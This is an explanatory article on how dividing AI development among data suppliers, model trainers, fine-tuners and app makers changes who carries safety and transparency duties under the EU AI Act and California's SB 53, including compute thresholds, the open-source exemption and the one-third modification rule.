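# How dividing AI development among separate organisations affects safety and transparency duties

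## The organisations behind an AI system and the duties they carry

Several organisations usually contribute to an AI product, such as a chatbot or a tool that screens job applications. One collects text and images, another trains a model on them, another adapts the model to a task, and another sells the finished product. Researchers call this network an AI supply chain or value chain. An organisation is upstream of those it supplies and downstream of those that supply it. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues traced links among about 9,700 organisations in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) and noted that one organisation often fills several roles.

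Governments have begun to impose safety and transparency duties on this work. Under the EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, whoever supplies a general-purpose AI model (which can perform a wide range of tasks and go into many products) must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Suppliers of the most powerful models must also evaluate and reduce risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft and intrusion. In the United States, California's SB 53 (2025) requires developers of the largest models to publish transparency reports and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Each of these duties belongs to a defined role, and a firm that does all the work itself fills every role. When several organisations share the work, a duty may fall on a different organisation, cover less, or apply to nobody.

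### From raw data to a finished product

Building an AI system starts with data. Some organisations copy web pages in bulk with programs called crawlers. Social media platforms collect what their users post, and specialist companies such as Scale AI pay people to write and label examples. A dataset builder then prepares the raw material by removing duplicates, harmful content and private information. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) divides the generative-AI supply chain into eight stages, beginning with the people who create the works that later become data. *The Files are in the Computer* (2024) points out that a dataset curator's selection affects what users further down the supply chain can generate, and so the copyright liability of companies the curator may never have dealt with.

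Pre-training comes next and gives a model its general abilities. A model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. The developer feeds the model enormous amounts of data and adjusts the weights little by little to improve its predictions. For leading models, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A handful of wealthy companies do most of the pre-training of frontier models, while universities and non-profits train smaller ones.

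The developer can keep the weights and sell access to the model over the internet, or publish them for anyone to download, which makes it an open-weight model. Other organisations can then fine-tune the published model by training it further on additional data, such as radiology images or legal documents. Wang, Selbst and colleagues observe in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2026) that an organisation can do this without knowing how the original developer built the model, and without the developer's knowledge.

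Two other techniques build new models from old ones. Merging combines the weights of existing models, for example by averaging them. Distillation trains a model to imitate the outputs of another, called the parent. It requires only those outputs, so it works even when the parent's weights are secret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who distilled a model with as few as 1,000 examples.

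A model still needs computers to run on, which hosting companies and cloud providers rent out, and software around it. An integrator supplies the software: a chat window, content filters, connections to other programs. The result is an AI system. GPT-5 is a model; ChatGPT is a system. At the far end of the chain stands the deployer, in EU terms an organisation that uses the system in its own activity, such as a bank that scores loan applicants. (SB 53 uses "deploy" differently, for making a model available to a third party.)

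Composer 2, a coding model released in March 2026, shows how these stages can be spread across companies. Moonshot AI, a Chinese laboratory, trained a model called Kimi K2.5 and published the weights. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor, which makes programming software, trained Kimi K2.5 further on a large dataset consisting mostly of code, then applied reinforcement learning, a method that rewards good outputs. Cursor accessed the model through a platform run by Fireworks AI, under a commercial partnership, according to a Moonshot statement that the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog. Cursor's launch announcement did not mention Kimi. After users found traces of it and asked, a Cursor executive confirmed the base model and said it accounted for about a quarter of the final model's computation, eWeek reported in *Cursor AI Admits Composer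 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech*.

### Measuring training compute

That last figure refers to training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) that go into training a model. Many laws use it as a threshold, so the method of counting matters. For large language models of the standard dense type, in which every parameter takes part in processing every piece of text, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an approximation:

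training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or a fragment of one. Processing the token takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, and the training algorithm uses about four more to work out how to correct each parameter. Developers may also estimate total operations from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds of use, the peak speed and the fraction of that speed achieved. The Commission accepts estimates within a 30% margin of error.

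Training compute depends on the amount of training data as well as the size of the model. In the Commission's worked examples, training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Training a model with only 600 million parameters on 36 trillion tokens takes more, at 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

Training compute is harder to count when a model is built from others, and the total can vary greatly with the method used. Under the guidelines, the compute behind merged weights counts towards the new model's total, so a merger of two models at 6 × 10^24 FLOP each starts at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. A developer who distils a model from a parent trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP does not count the parent's training compute, but must count the compute used to generate the parent's outputs if those outputs are not public.

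### How laws choose who carries a duty

Lawmakers have three main hooks for attaching a duty to an organisation: an act, a market role and a size.

SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a model above the statute's compute threshold. An organisation that only gathers data, or only sells somebody else's model, does not meet this definition.

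The EU AI Act assigns duties mainly by market role. A model's provider is, in short, whoever develops it or has it developed and places it on the EU market under its own name. Teichmann, in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (2026), reads "placing on the market" as attaching obligations to whichever entity effectively controls a product's entry into the EU. A laboratory that trains a model but never supplies it to anyone has no such market role, however large the model.

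The laws then use size to sort the organisations or models already covered because of what an organisation does or the role it holds. As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Above 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk and so belongs to the stricter tier. SB 53 sets its compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP and applies its heaviest duties only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

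Size is a convenient threshold because a developer can calculate it in advance, but the Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. Wang and colleagues argue that such thresholds miss harmful systems that need little compute and catch harmless ones that need a lot. A size threshold is also the trigger most vulnerable to dividing work among organisations, since each may stay below a threshold that their combined total would cross. The counting rules for merged weights and for affiliates therefore deserve as much attention as the thresholds.

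### An invented chain

To compare laws, suppose a non-profit builds a dataset of 15 trillion tokens from web pages and publishes it. A university lab uses the dataset to train a model with 8 billion parameters and releases the weights. The training compute, by the Commission's formula, is 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. A company fine-tunes the model on another billion tokens of employment records and sells access to the result. A second company builds a job-screening app on the fine-tuned model and sells it to employers. Suppose also that an integrated firm does all of this work itself and sells the same app.

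| Organisation | Work | Hooks that could reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset non-profit | Collects, filters and publishes the training data | None of the three: it trains nothing and supplies no model |
| University lab | Trains the model and releases its weights | Act; market role, if the release counts as commercial supply; size, above 10^23 FLOP but below 10^25 |
| Fine-tuning company | Trains the model further and sells access | Act and market role; its own compute is only 4.8 × 10^19 FLOP |
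| App company | Builds the app and sells it | Market role, as supplier of a system |
| Integrated firm | All of the above | Act, market role and size together |

The upper half of this chain closely resembles a real one. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) describes how Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre trained models of 8 and 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, drawing on FineWeb-2, a public web dataset. They released the weights under a permissive licence, along with the training code and data preparation scripts. By the same formula, training the larger model took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold for the EU's stricter tier.

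### What can happen to a duty when the work is divided

When separate organisations divide AI development, a duty that an integrated firm would carry can stay with the organisation that does the relevant work, move to another organisation, narrow, or be lost.

Whoever sells a finished system keeps mostly the same duties when development is divided. Under the EU rules for high-risk systems, both the app company and the integrated firm would have to manage a hiring tool's risks, document it and put it through a conformity assessment. These duties are harder for the app company to meet because it depends on what the upstream organisations have written down, while the integrated firm can consult its own training records. Teichmann describes the quality of the upstream documents as decisive for everyone downstream.

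An organisation takes on another's duties when its conduct puts it in that organisation's role. Wang and colleagues cite the AI Act's rule that a deployer who substantially modifies a system, or changes its purpose, legally becomes its provider. An employer that rebuilt the screening app for another use could therefore take on duties that were originally the seller's.

Fine-tuning typically narrows what a developer must document. Teichmann notes that, under the Act's recitals, a fine-tuner should document mainly its own changes and rely on the original developer's documents for the rest. The integrated firm would have to account for all its training data, whereas the fine-tuning company accounts for one billion tokens and leaves 15 trillion to the university lab. Together they cover all the data if the lab has the same duty for its part. But if the lab is exempt, most of the data goes unaccounted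 for, even though the fine-tuner has done everything the law requires.

Dividing the work can create a gap, where nobody carries a duty that one integrated firm would carry. California's SB 53 provides an example. A firm with $2 billion in revenue that trains a model above 10^26 FLOP must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks. If an independent laboratory with $100 million in revenue trains the same model and licenses it to the firm, nobody has to publish the framework. The laboratory still owes a basic transparency report but is too small to owe the framework, and the firm has not trained a model. If the firm controlled the laboratory, the affiliate rule would pool their revenues and the duty would return. California's legislature left this gap knowingly. Its findings mention the wish to spare smaller companies and acknowledge that their models may one day require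 further legislation.

Dividing development among organisations is not a problem in itself, as long as someone is answerable in the end. Wang and colleagues compare it with product liability, where every business in the chain of sale is liable to an injured customer and the court leaves those businesses to settle among themselves who finally pays. The difficulty with AI, in their view, is that after fine-tuning nobody can cleanly separate the original model's behaviour from what the fine-tuner added, so finding out who is responsible becomes slow and expensive.

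### Reasons for dividing the work, and four questions to keep apart

Organisations divide AI development mostly for reasons unrelated to the law. Cen and colleagues attribute supply chains to specialisation, since an organisation that concentrates on one part of the work gets better at it. Cost is just as important. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes supply chains as a way for firms to obtain technology, data and expertise they could not afford to produce. In the invented chain, the fine-tuning company uses one fifteen-thousandth of the compute that the university lab used. Open science is a third motive. The Apertus team explicitly says that it publishes every component so that others can audit the model and build on it.

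Organisations that divide development because computing power is scarce may also stop doing so when one of them gets enough. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor gained access to SpaceX's hardware through a partnership deal, is now training models from scratch, and may soon stop relying on Moonshot's.

Discussions of divided development chains often treat four questions as one, though each needs different evidence. The first is whether the wording of a law allows a gap, which one well-chosen hypothetical can settle when read against the law's definitions and exemptions. The second is whether organisations actually divide the work as the hypothetical supposes, which takes counts and case histories to answer. The third is whether duties then go unperformed, which only published documents and reported incidents can show. Integrated firms need the same check, because a firm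 can carry a duty and neglect it. The fourth is whether anyone divided the work to escape a duty, which is what avoidance means here. Answering it requires evidence of motive, such as internal documents or a reorganisation that makes little sense apart from the rule it sidesteps.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the next. The Composer 2 episode shows that chains of this kind exist and that users may not learn where a model came from. It does not establish that any law required Cursor to name Kimi at launch, let alone that Cursor chose an outside model to escape a duty. The development of Apertus was just as divided, yet its makers designed it to comply with the AI Act's data provisions and disclosed far more than most developers of open-weight models do.

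Motive is the hardest of the four to establish, because the same arrangement can serve several ends. Hopkins and colleagues list liability avoidance and the outsourcing of risk among the forces that shape AI supply chains, along with dependence on scarce resources and the difficulty of coordination. Wang and colleagues warn that rules tied to technical features give companies an incentive to design around them. Both arguments concern firms' incentives, which a particular company may not have acted on. For example, a company that buys in a model because it cannot afford to train one may shed a duty without having looked at the statute.

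## Who counts as a model's provider under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places the duties for a general-purpose model on its provider. When several organisations share the work on a model, who must document it depends on which of them, if any, meets the Act's definition of a provider.

### The definition and the four duties

The European Commission's *Article 3* page, part of an online guide to the Act, reproduces the definitions. Four of them work together:

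- A provider of a general-purpose model is a person or body that develops the model, or has somebody else develop it, and places it on the market "under its own name or trademark", for payment or free (Article 3(3)).
- Placing on the market means making the model available in the EU for the first time (Article 3(9)).
- Making available means supplying the model for distribution or use in the EU "in the course of a commercial activity", again paid or free (Article 3(10)).
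- A general-purpose model "displays significant generality", can competently perform many distinct tasks and can go into a variety of downstream systems. The definition leaves out models that serve for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market (Article 3(63)).

A provider must have created or commissioned the model and must supply it commercially in the EU, but need not be based there. A firm that keeps a model in-house can still be a provider, because the European Commission also treats a model as placed on the market when a firm uses it in internal processes that are essential for serving third parties or that affect people's rights.

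The European Commission's *Article 53* page gives the provider's duties as they stand after an amendment of July 2026. A provider must:

- keep technical documentation of the model, including how it trained and tested the model and the results of its evaluation, and hand this to the authorities on request;
- give firms that want to build the model into their own systems enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own legal obligations;
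- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes finding and respecting the opt-outs that rights holders attach to their works;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content, using the AI Office's template. (The AI Office is the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.)

An organisation that only supplies data has none of these duties, because it is not an "operator" under the Act. Article 3 defines an operator as a provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer or distributor.

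In the invented chain, the dataset non-profit has no duties under Article 53 for its 15-trillion-token dataset. The university lab is the first organisation with duties concerning the data, although it collected none of it. An integrated firm that crawled the web itself could check its own logs to see which sites had opted out at the time. The lab has only the records the non-profit chose to keep, and Article 53 does not require the non-profit to keep any.

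### Commissioned models, repositories and consortia

The definition does not settle who the provider is in every shared project, so the European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models give examples. The Commission approved a draft in July 2025 and adopted the final text, C(2025) 7719, on 19 November 2025. The paragraph numbers changed, so references in early commentary may not match the final text. The guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The law firm Clifford Chance (2025) found the examples of placing a model on the market useful but not sufficient on their own.

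A company that has a model developed on its behalf and places it on the market is the model's provider. The contractor that trained the model has no duties under Article 53, although it knows the most about the training. The company can use the contract to require the documents it needs from the contractor, and it is in a strong position to do so before it has paid.

However, a commissioned model can be hard to distinguish from a purchased one. When a developer makes a model and then supplies it to its first customer on the EU market, the developer is the provider. The examples give no test for telling the two situations apart. If a laboratory has half-finished a model when a customer agrees to fund the rest, either rule could apply.

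A developer that uploads its model to somebody else's online repository remains the provider. First uploading a model for download in the EU counts as placing it on the market, as does first supplying it through a cloud service, an app or an API (a connection through which other programs can use the model). The repository's host does not take over the developer's duties, and the authorities cannot treat it as the provider even if the uploader is anonymous or no longer exists.

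When a consortium develops a model, the provider is usually the coordinator but sometimes the consortium itself. The Apertus models came from a broadly similar collaboration. If the coordinator is the provider, the other members carry none of the four duties, even if one of them did all the training, and the coordinator has to obtain the facts from them. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so choosing a coordinator with little money cannot lower the maximum below €15 million, though a small institute may be unable to pay that much.

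Some organisation carries the duties in all these cases, but the cases differ in how directly that organisation knows the facts it must report and whether a contract entitles it to obtain them.

### When the developer excludes the EU

Developers outside the EU can decline the role of provider. Suppose a developer outside the EU supplies a model to a company in the same country, and the company builds the model into a system sold in the EU. The Commission wants every general-purpose model used in the EU to comply with the Act, so it treats the model as placed on the market once the system is. The developer is then the provider by default, even if it has never dealt with a European customer. But if the developer has excluded the EU market "in a clear and unequivocal way", including the use of the model in systems meant for that market, the company that built the system becomes the model's provider.

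The integrator may know too little to comply fully. It can test the finished model and document the results, but it cannot reconstruct how another organisation trained it. It can adopt a copyright policy for its own future conduct, but that would not remedy past crawling that ignored opt-outs. It can summarise the training data only if the developer published the data or a good description of it, as the Apertus team did.

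The integrator may not know which tier of duties applies, because the developer may not have published the details needed to work out whether the model's training compute exceeded 10^25 FLOP. If it did, the integrator must notify the Commission and assess and reduce systemic risks, in addition to the four basic duties.

The developer has little reason to help the integrator. Because the developer has excluded the EU, Article 53 does not require it to give the integrator any documents, and the integrator may be breaking the licence by selling there.

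Under the guidelines, providers of models that reached the market before 2 August 2025 need not retrain them where information about the training data is unavailable, as long as they disclose and justify this. The integrator of a newer model does not get this relief and would have to ask for similar treatment. The AI Office might consider such a request, since it has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use formal powers when those fail, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

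The rule therefore works best as a deterrent. An integrator will probably choose another model if it reads the guidelines in time. Otherwise, it will have duties it cannot fully perform.

The Commission's reading also has a legal weakness, because Article 3(3) requires a provider to have developed the model or had it developed, and an integrator that takes an existing model has done neither. The Court may still accept the reading because it serves the purpose of the Act. But if the Court kept to the words of the definition, the integrator would not be the provider, the developer would have excluded itself, and nobody would have the four duties. An integrated firm selling the same system would have all four, because the Commission considers a firm's own model to be on the market once the system containing it is.

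The boundary between a model and a system is also uncertain. The Act defines "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model" but not "AI model". *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) argues that this leaves it unclear who bears provider obligations in complex products, and proposes treating only components with trained parameters as models. For example, in a program that retrieves documents and passes them to a language model, the language model would count as a model, but the part that only retrieves data would not.

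### Whether a university's release is commercial

The university lab in the invented chain gives its weights away, but the Act can still apply to it because free supply can be commercial. Article 3 does not define "commercial activity", and the guidelines refer to the European Commission's *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022), a general handbook on product law.

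EDANA, a trade association for makers of nonwoven fabrics, sets out the usual product-law test for commercial activity in its product safety guidelines. An activity is commercial if it takes place in a business-related context. Non-profit organisations can meet this test, depending on how regularly they supply the product, what kind of product it is and what they intend.

A lab that publishes a single model alongside a research paper has a good argument that it is not engaged in commerce, but the argument is much weaker for a lab that releases a new version every few months, helps companies install it and looks for industrial partners. The nature of the product points towards commerce in both cases, because companies can readily build a permissively licensed model with 8 billion parameters into things they sell.

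A footnote in the European Commission's July guidelines favours the lab but creates no exemption. The Commission explained that it had changed its proposed compute threshold for general-purpose models because several of its smaller examples came from academic groups or research non-profits, which had trained them only for research. It considered those models unrepresentative of what the Act should cover. The lab's model used 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, about seven times the final threshold.

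The Eclipse Foundation, which hosts open-source software projects, points to exceptions for open-source software in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. Under that law, supplying open-source software is not a commercial activity if its maker does not monetise it, or if the supplier is a non-profit that puts all its earnings after costs towards non-profit aims. Article 3 of the AI Act contains no such exceptions.

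This difference may mean that legislators, who knew how to exempt non-profits, chose not to, or it may be that the same phrase should have the same meaning across EU product law. Hugging Face, which runs a large platform for sharing models, reads the Act generously in the guide *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules*, which places development outside commercial activity beyond the Act's scope. That is correct but incomplete, because it does not tell a university which of its activities are commercial.

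In *The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, Veale and Quintais (2025) conclude that the scope of the rules may undermine the policy's goals and allow regulatory avoidance, citing non-commercial models, open-source models and fine-tuning as examples. Their conclusion is based on what the text permits, not on evidence that companies have avoided the rules in these ways.

A company that pays a university to train a model on its behalf, and then markets the model under its own name, is the provider. It cannot avoid a provider's duties by having a non-profit do the training.

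The reply fails where the company commissioned nothing. In the hypothetical chain, the fine-tuning company took a model that the lab had already released. If that release was not commercial, the lab is not a provider. The fine-tuning company is not one either, because its 4.8 × 10^19 FLOP are far below a third of the original training compute, the point at which the Commission normally starts to treat a modifier as a provider. Nor is the app company, which has not developed a model. A model can then be in commercial use across the EU without anyone having to document it, adopt a copyright policy for it or summarise its training data.

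The Commission could try to close this gap by extending the approach it takes to models from outside the EU, treating the lab's model as placed on the market when the first commercial system containing it appears. The guidelines do not do this. Such an extension would also be hard on the lab, which would become a provider because of what a company it may never have heard of did.

This seems to be a gap in the text, but it is narrower than "non-commercial" suggests. It exists only if the lab has no business-related purpose, which an ambitious lab with corporate partners would struggle to show.

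### The open-source exemption

If the lab's release is commercial, the lab may still qualify for a partial exemption under Article 53(2), which removes the duties to keep technical documentation and to inform downstream firms. A provider from outside the EU also does not have to appoint a representative there. The copyright policy and the training-data summary remain compulsory because, as the European Commission notes, an open release does not necessarily reveal much about the training data or whether copyright was respected.

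To qualify, the provider must publish the weights, the model's architecture and information on its use, including its capabilities, limitations and the technical means of integrating it. The licence must allow anyone to obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. The guidelines are fairly strict about licences and money:

| | Compatible with the exemption | Forfeits the exemption |
|---|---|---|
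| Licence terms | Crediting the authors; sharing modified versions on the same terms; proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses | Research-only or non-commercial use; a ban on redistribution; an extra licence above a certain number of users; separate commercial licences for particular uses |
| Payment | Optional support, extensions or premium versions | Free academic use but paid business use; support that users must buy; hosting solely on the provider's own paid or advertising-funded platform |
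| Personal data | Processing strictly for the model's security, without commercial gain | Any other processing of personal data as a condition of access |

Many models loosely called open fail these tests, since a developer can publish the weights and still forbid commercial use. A licence that excludes the EU would presumably fail too, because it restricts who may use the model. An integrator that became the provider of such a model would owe all four duties, even though the weights are public.

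The exemption does not apply to systemic-risk models, whatever their licence. According to the European Commission's Q&A *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, this is because users can more easily circumvent or remove an openly released model's safeguards, and its developer may find it harder to take the measures the Act requires after release. The developer may therefore need to assess and reduce systemic risks before release.

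Veale and Quintais also count the exemption for open-source models as a loophole. The strongest defence of the exemption is that it removes paperwork where the provider has already made much of the information public. An app company can examine and test an open-weight model directly, but not a model it can reach only over the internet. The legislators also wanted to encourage research and innovation, and the two duties most relevant to authors and publishers still apply.

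This defence is persuasive for the information that the provider has to publish, but it does not cover everything that the exemption removes. Weights do not show how a developer trained and tested a model, or which evaluations it ran and what the results were. A careful lab will publish these things anyway, but the exemption does not require it to.

The defence is also less convincing further down the chain. An exempt licence can, but need not, require recipients to share modified versions on the same terms. Without that condition, the fine-tuning company in the invented chain can train the lab's open model a little further and sell access to the result while keeping the new weights secret. The company's fine-tuning uses too little compute to make it a model provider, and the lab is exempt from the documentation duties, so nobody has to prepare technical documentation for the closed version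 or explain it to the app company. An integrated firm that trained the same model from scratch and kept its weights secret would have to do both.

The same firm could also publish its weights and claim the exemption, so the law does not reward division as such. But dividing the work lets one company keep its product closed while benefiting from another's decision to release its model openly.

### Who supervises the finished system

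Separate ownership can also change which authority supervises an AI system. The Commission, through the AI Office, supervises all general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most of the AI systems that companies build on them. Under the original Act, the AI Office also monitored a system if the same provider had developed both the system and its underlying model.

In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council of the EU widened this rule through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. The AI Office now has exclusive competence over a system if the system and its model have the same provider, or if their providers belong to the same undertaking, which in EU law is an economic unit that can contain several companies. The change entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. The division of competence between the AI Office and national authorities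 was one of five political topics for negotiation that April, according to a note by the Council of the EU (2026).

The new rule has several exceptions, which leave the following systems with other authorities:

- systems related to products under the EU safety legislation listed in the Act's first annex, such as medical devices;
- high-risk systems for critical infrastructure;
- certain systems that police forces, border authorities or financial institutions provide;
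- high-risk systems for the administration of justice;
- systems that EU institutions place on the market or use, which the European Data Protection Supervisor oversees.

The AI Office also supervises any system that is, or forms part of, a very large online platform or search engine, whoever developed the model.

If one firm developed both the job-screening app and the model it uses, the AI Office supervises both. It also receives reports of serious incidents once the rules for high-risk systems of this kind apply, from December 2027. A national authority that suspects a violation can ask the AI Office to act, and the Office must answer within four months. If the app company is independent of the model's developer, the AI Office supervises only the model, and a national authority supervises the app and receives the incident reports. In both cases, employers that use the app answer to national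 authorities, unless they belong to the provider's group.

An integrated firm could change its supervisor by selling its model team to an outside buyer, but not by moving the team into a subsidiary, since the two companies would still form one undertaking. The app's legal requirements would stay the same after a sale, so changing supervisor alone seems a poor reason to sell. A joint venture or a large minority stake is harder to classify, because the new rule sets no ownership percentage.

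Splitting supervision between two bodies makes it harder to respond when something goes wrong. A national authority investigating whether the app rejects qualified applicants may need to know how the lab trained the model. It can request technical documentation from a model provider, but a lab that qualifies for the open-source exemption isn't required to have any. The think tank CERRE (2025) sees a potential gap when serious incidents involve systems built on models below the systemic-risk tier, because providers of those models have only limited obligations to help reduce risks after release. The app company would have to investigate the incident using whatever the lab had published.

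## When changing a model makes someone responsible for it in the EU

The fine-tuning company in the invented chain does not take on a provider's duties because it changes the university lab's model too little. According to the AI Act's recitals, fine-tuning can produce a new model, but the Act contains no test for how much change is enough, so the European Commission set out its own in the guidelines.

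### The one-third rule

Under the guidelines, a downstream modifier (an organisation that changes another developer's model without acting on that developer's behalf) becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

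The lab's model took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train, so the threshold is a third of that, 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP. The fine-tuning company would have to train the model on another 5 trillion tokens to reach it. It used one billion, which required about 0.007% of the original compute.

If a modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, it uses a fixed threshold instead. This is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the original is a systemic-risk model, and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) if it is not. The fixed thresholds are almost always lower than those based on the original's actual compute. If nobody could estimate the lab's compute, the fine-tuning company would become a provider after about 700 billion tokens rather than 5 trillion. A developer that doesn't disclose its training compute can therefore unintentionally cause its customers to take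 on provider duties, which gives them a reason to ask for the figure.

A modifier that crosses the threshold has duties only for its modification. Its documentation has to describe the change, and its copyright policy and training-data summary need to cover only the data it added. Whoever becomes the provider of a modified systemic-risk model also takes on the stricter duties for such models.

Below the threshold, a modifier has no duties as a model provider. The fine-tuning company does not have to summarise even its own billion tokens of employment records. If an integrated firm further trained its own model on the same records, the Commission would treat the work as part of the original model's lifecycle, and the firm would have to update its technical documentation. Contracts may impose some of the missing duties. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and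 final guidelines, advises original developers to consider what their licences should require of modifiers, such as information about performance.

Some developers let customers fine-tune a model over the internet without giving them its weights, so it can be unclear which of them modified the model. The Commission decides this case by case and considers control of the weights an important factor. The developer might therefore have to account for new data that the customer alone chose, while the customer has no duties.

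### Why the Commission chose a third

The Commission expects this much training to change the model enough that regulators and customers need new documentation. The modifier has probably also used enough new data to justify requiring a copyright policy and a summary of that data. If the original is a systemic-risk model, its developer cannot reasonably foresee how such a large change will affect the risks.

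The threshold is relative so that it treats small and large models alike. The compute needed to train on a given amount of text is proportional to the model's number of parameters, so a fixed threshold would catch light changes to large models and miss heavy changes to small ones. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025) proposed a fixed threshold of about 3 × 10^21 FLOP for ordinary general-purpose models. The fine-tuning company would have reached that limit after training on about 60 billion tokens. Its threshold under the final rule is about 80 times higher.

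The Commission says that few modifications currently meet the criterion, which it calls "primarily forward-looking". Modifications that use a lot of reinforcement learning may already meet it. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, cite an estimate that post-training, the work done after pre-training, may have taken 40% of the compute behind OpenAI's reasoning model o1. By that estimate, if a separate company had done the post-training, it would have used two-thirds as much compute as the original developer, twice the threshold of one-third.

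Composer 2 may be a clearer case. A Cursor executive said that Kimi K2.5 accounted for about a quarter of Composer 2's total compute. If so, Cursor used about three times as much compute as went into Kimi K2.5, or nine times the threshold. Some of Cursor's compute may not count, because reinforcement learning uses much of its compute to generate answers, and outside the systemic-risk tier the Commission counts only compute that directly updates a model's parameters. But Cursor's total is so far above the threshold that Cursor may well be the provider of the modified model if it supplies Composer 2 in the EU.

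### Three modifiers in a row

Suppose three unrelated companies train the lab's model further, one after another, each using 30% of the lab's compute. Each adds 2.16 × 10^23 FLOP by training on 4.5 trillion tokens, and so stays below the threshold. Together they add about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is 90% of what the lab used. A single company that did all this training would be a provider and would have to summarise the 13.5 trillion tokens of new data, but none of the three companies has to summarise its share.

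The guidelines contain no rule for adding up successive modifications. They also do not specify which model counts as the "original model" when a company modifies one that has already been modified. If it is the model the company received, the threshold rises at every step, from 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP for the first company to 3.1 × 10^23 for the second and 3.8 × 10^23 for the third.

A firm probably could not create this gap by hiring three contractors, since their work would count as its own. The companies would have to be independent. The Commission could argue that the last version differs significantly from the lab's model, because the one-third measure is only indicative. But this would make the last company responsible for a change made mostly by others. If its duties covered only its own modification, two-thirds of the added data would still go unreported.

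### Which operations count

The Commission defines training compute in two ways. For ordinary general-purpose models, training compute includes only the operations that directly contribute to updating the model's parameters. To determine whether a model belongs in the systemic-risk tier, a developer must calculate cumulative compute, which generally includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

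Cumulative compute covers pre-training, fine-tuning and the training of any existing weights that the developer merges in or starts from. It also covers generating private synthetic data (training examples produced by a model), including examples the developer discards. Generating publicly accessible synthetic data does not count, because a developer may be unable to distinguish it from other public data. Developers also leave out compute used for evaluations, safety tests and research that improves the model only through what people learn from it. They do not count the training of distillation parents (models that the new model learns to imitate) or of auxiliary models, such as one that scores answers during reinforcement learning.

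The effect of dividing the work depends on the technique:

| Work | Cumulative total in one firm | When two organisations share the work |
|---|---|---|
| Train a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, then train it further with 2 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 | The developer is at 9 × 10^24; the modifier adds 22% of the original |
| Generate synthetic data with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, then train on it with 7 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 if the data stay private | 1.1 × 10^25 if the data stay private; 7 × 10^24 if the supplier publishes them |
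| Merge two models trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each | 1.2 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25, but the merging organisation may not be a provider |
| Generate private outputs from a parent model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, then train a new model on them with 10^24 | 3 × 10^24, whatever the parent took to train | 3 × 10^24, whatever the parent took to train |

Compute used to generate synthetic data counts towards a model's compute total unless the data is published, regardless of who owns the supplier. A company that buys private synthetic data must include the compute its supplier used, so it needs that figure from the supplier. An integrated firm could also lower its total by publishing its data, but its competitors could then use it. A non-profit data supplier may publish routinely. The exclusion for published data is therefore likely to benefit divided chains more often than integrated firms, even if nobody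 intended this.

If an outside company merges two laboratories' models, the guidelines leave unclear which compute to compare with a third of the original model's training compute. Merging itself takes almost no compute, so the company is not a provider if only that counts. If the second model's training also counts as part of the modification, and it took as much compute as the first's, the figure is 100% and the company is a provider. An integrated firm that merged its own models would be the provider either way.

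The compute total for a distilled model is the same whether one firm or two did the work, but distillation can produce a capable model that looks small by that measure. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens of a parent's output takes 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP, just under the Commission's rule of thumb for general-purpose models. Training the parent may have taken 500 times as much. The Commission can still classify the new model as general-purpose if it performs a wide enough range of tasks. Hacker and Holweg would presume that a model distilled from one above the threshold has inherited its abilities, unless there is evidence to the contrary. They would also treat it as a new model, so the company that distilled it would have a provider's full duties, not just those for a modification.

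### The trigger that the final guidelines left out

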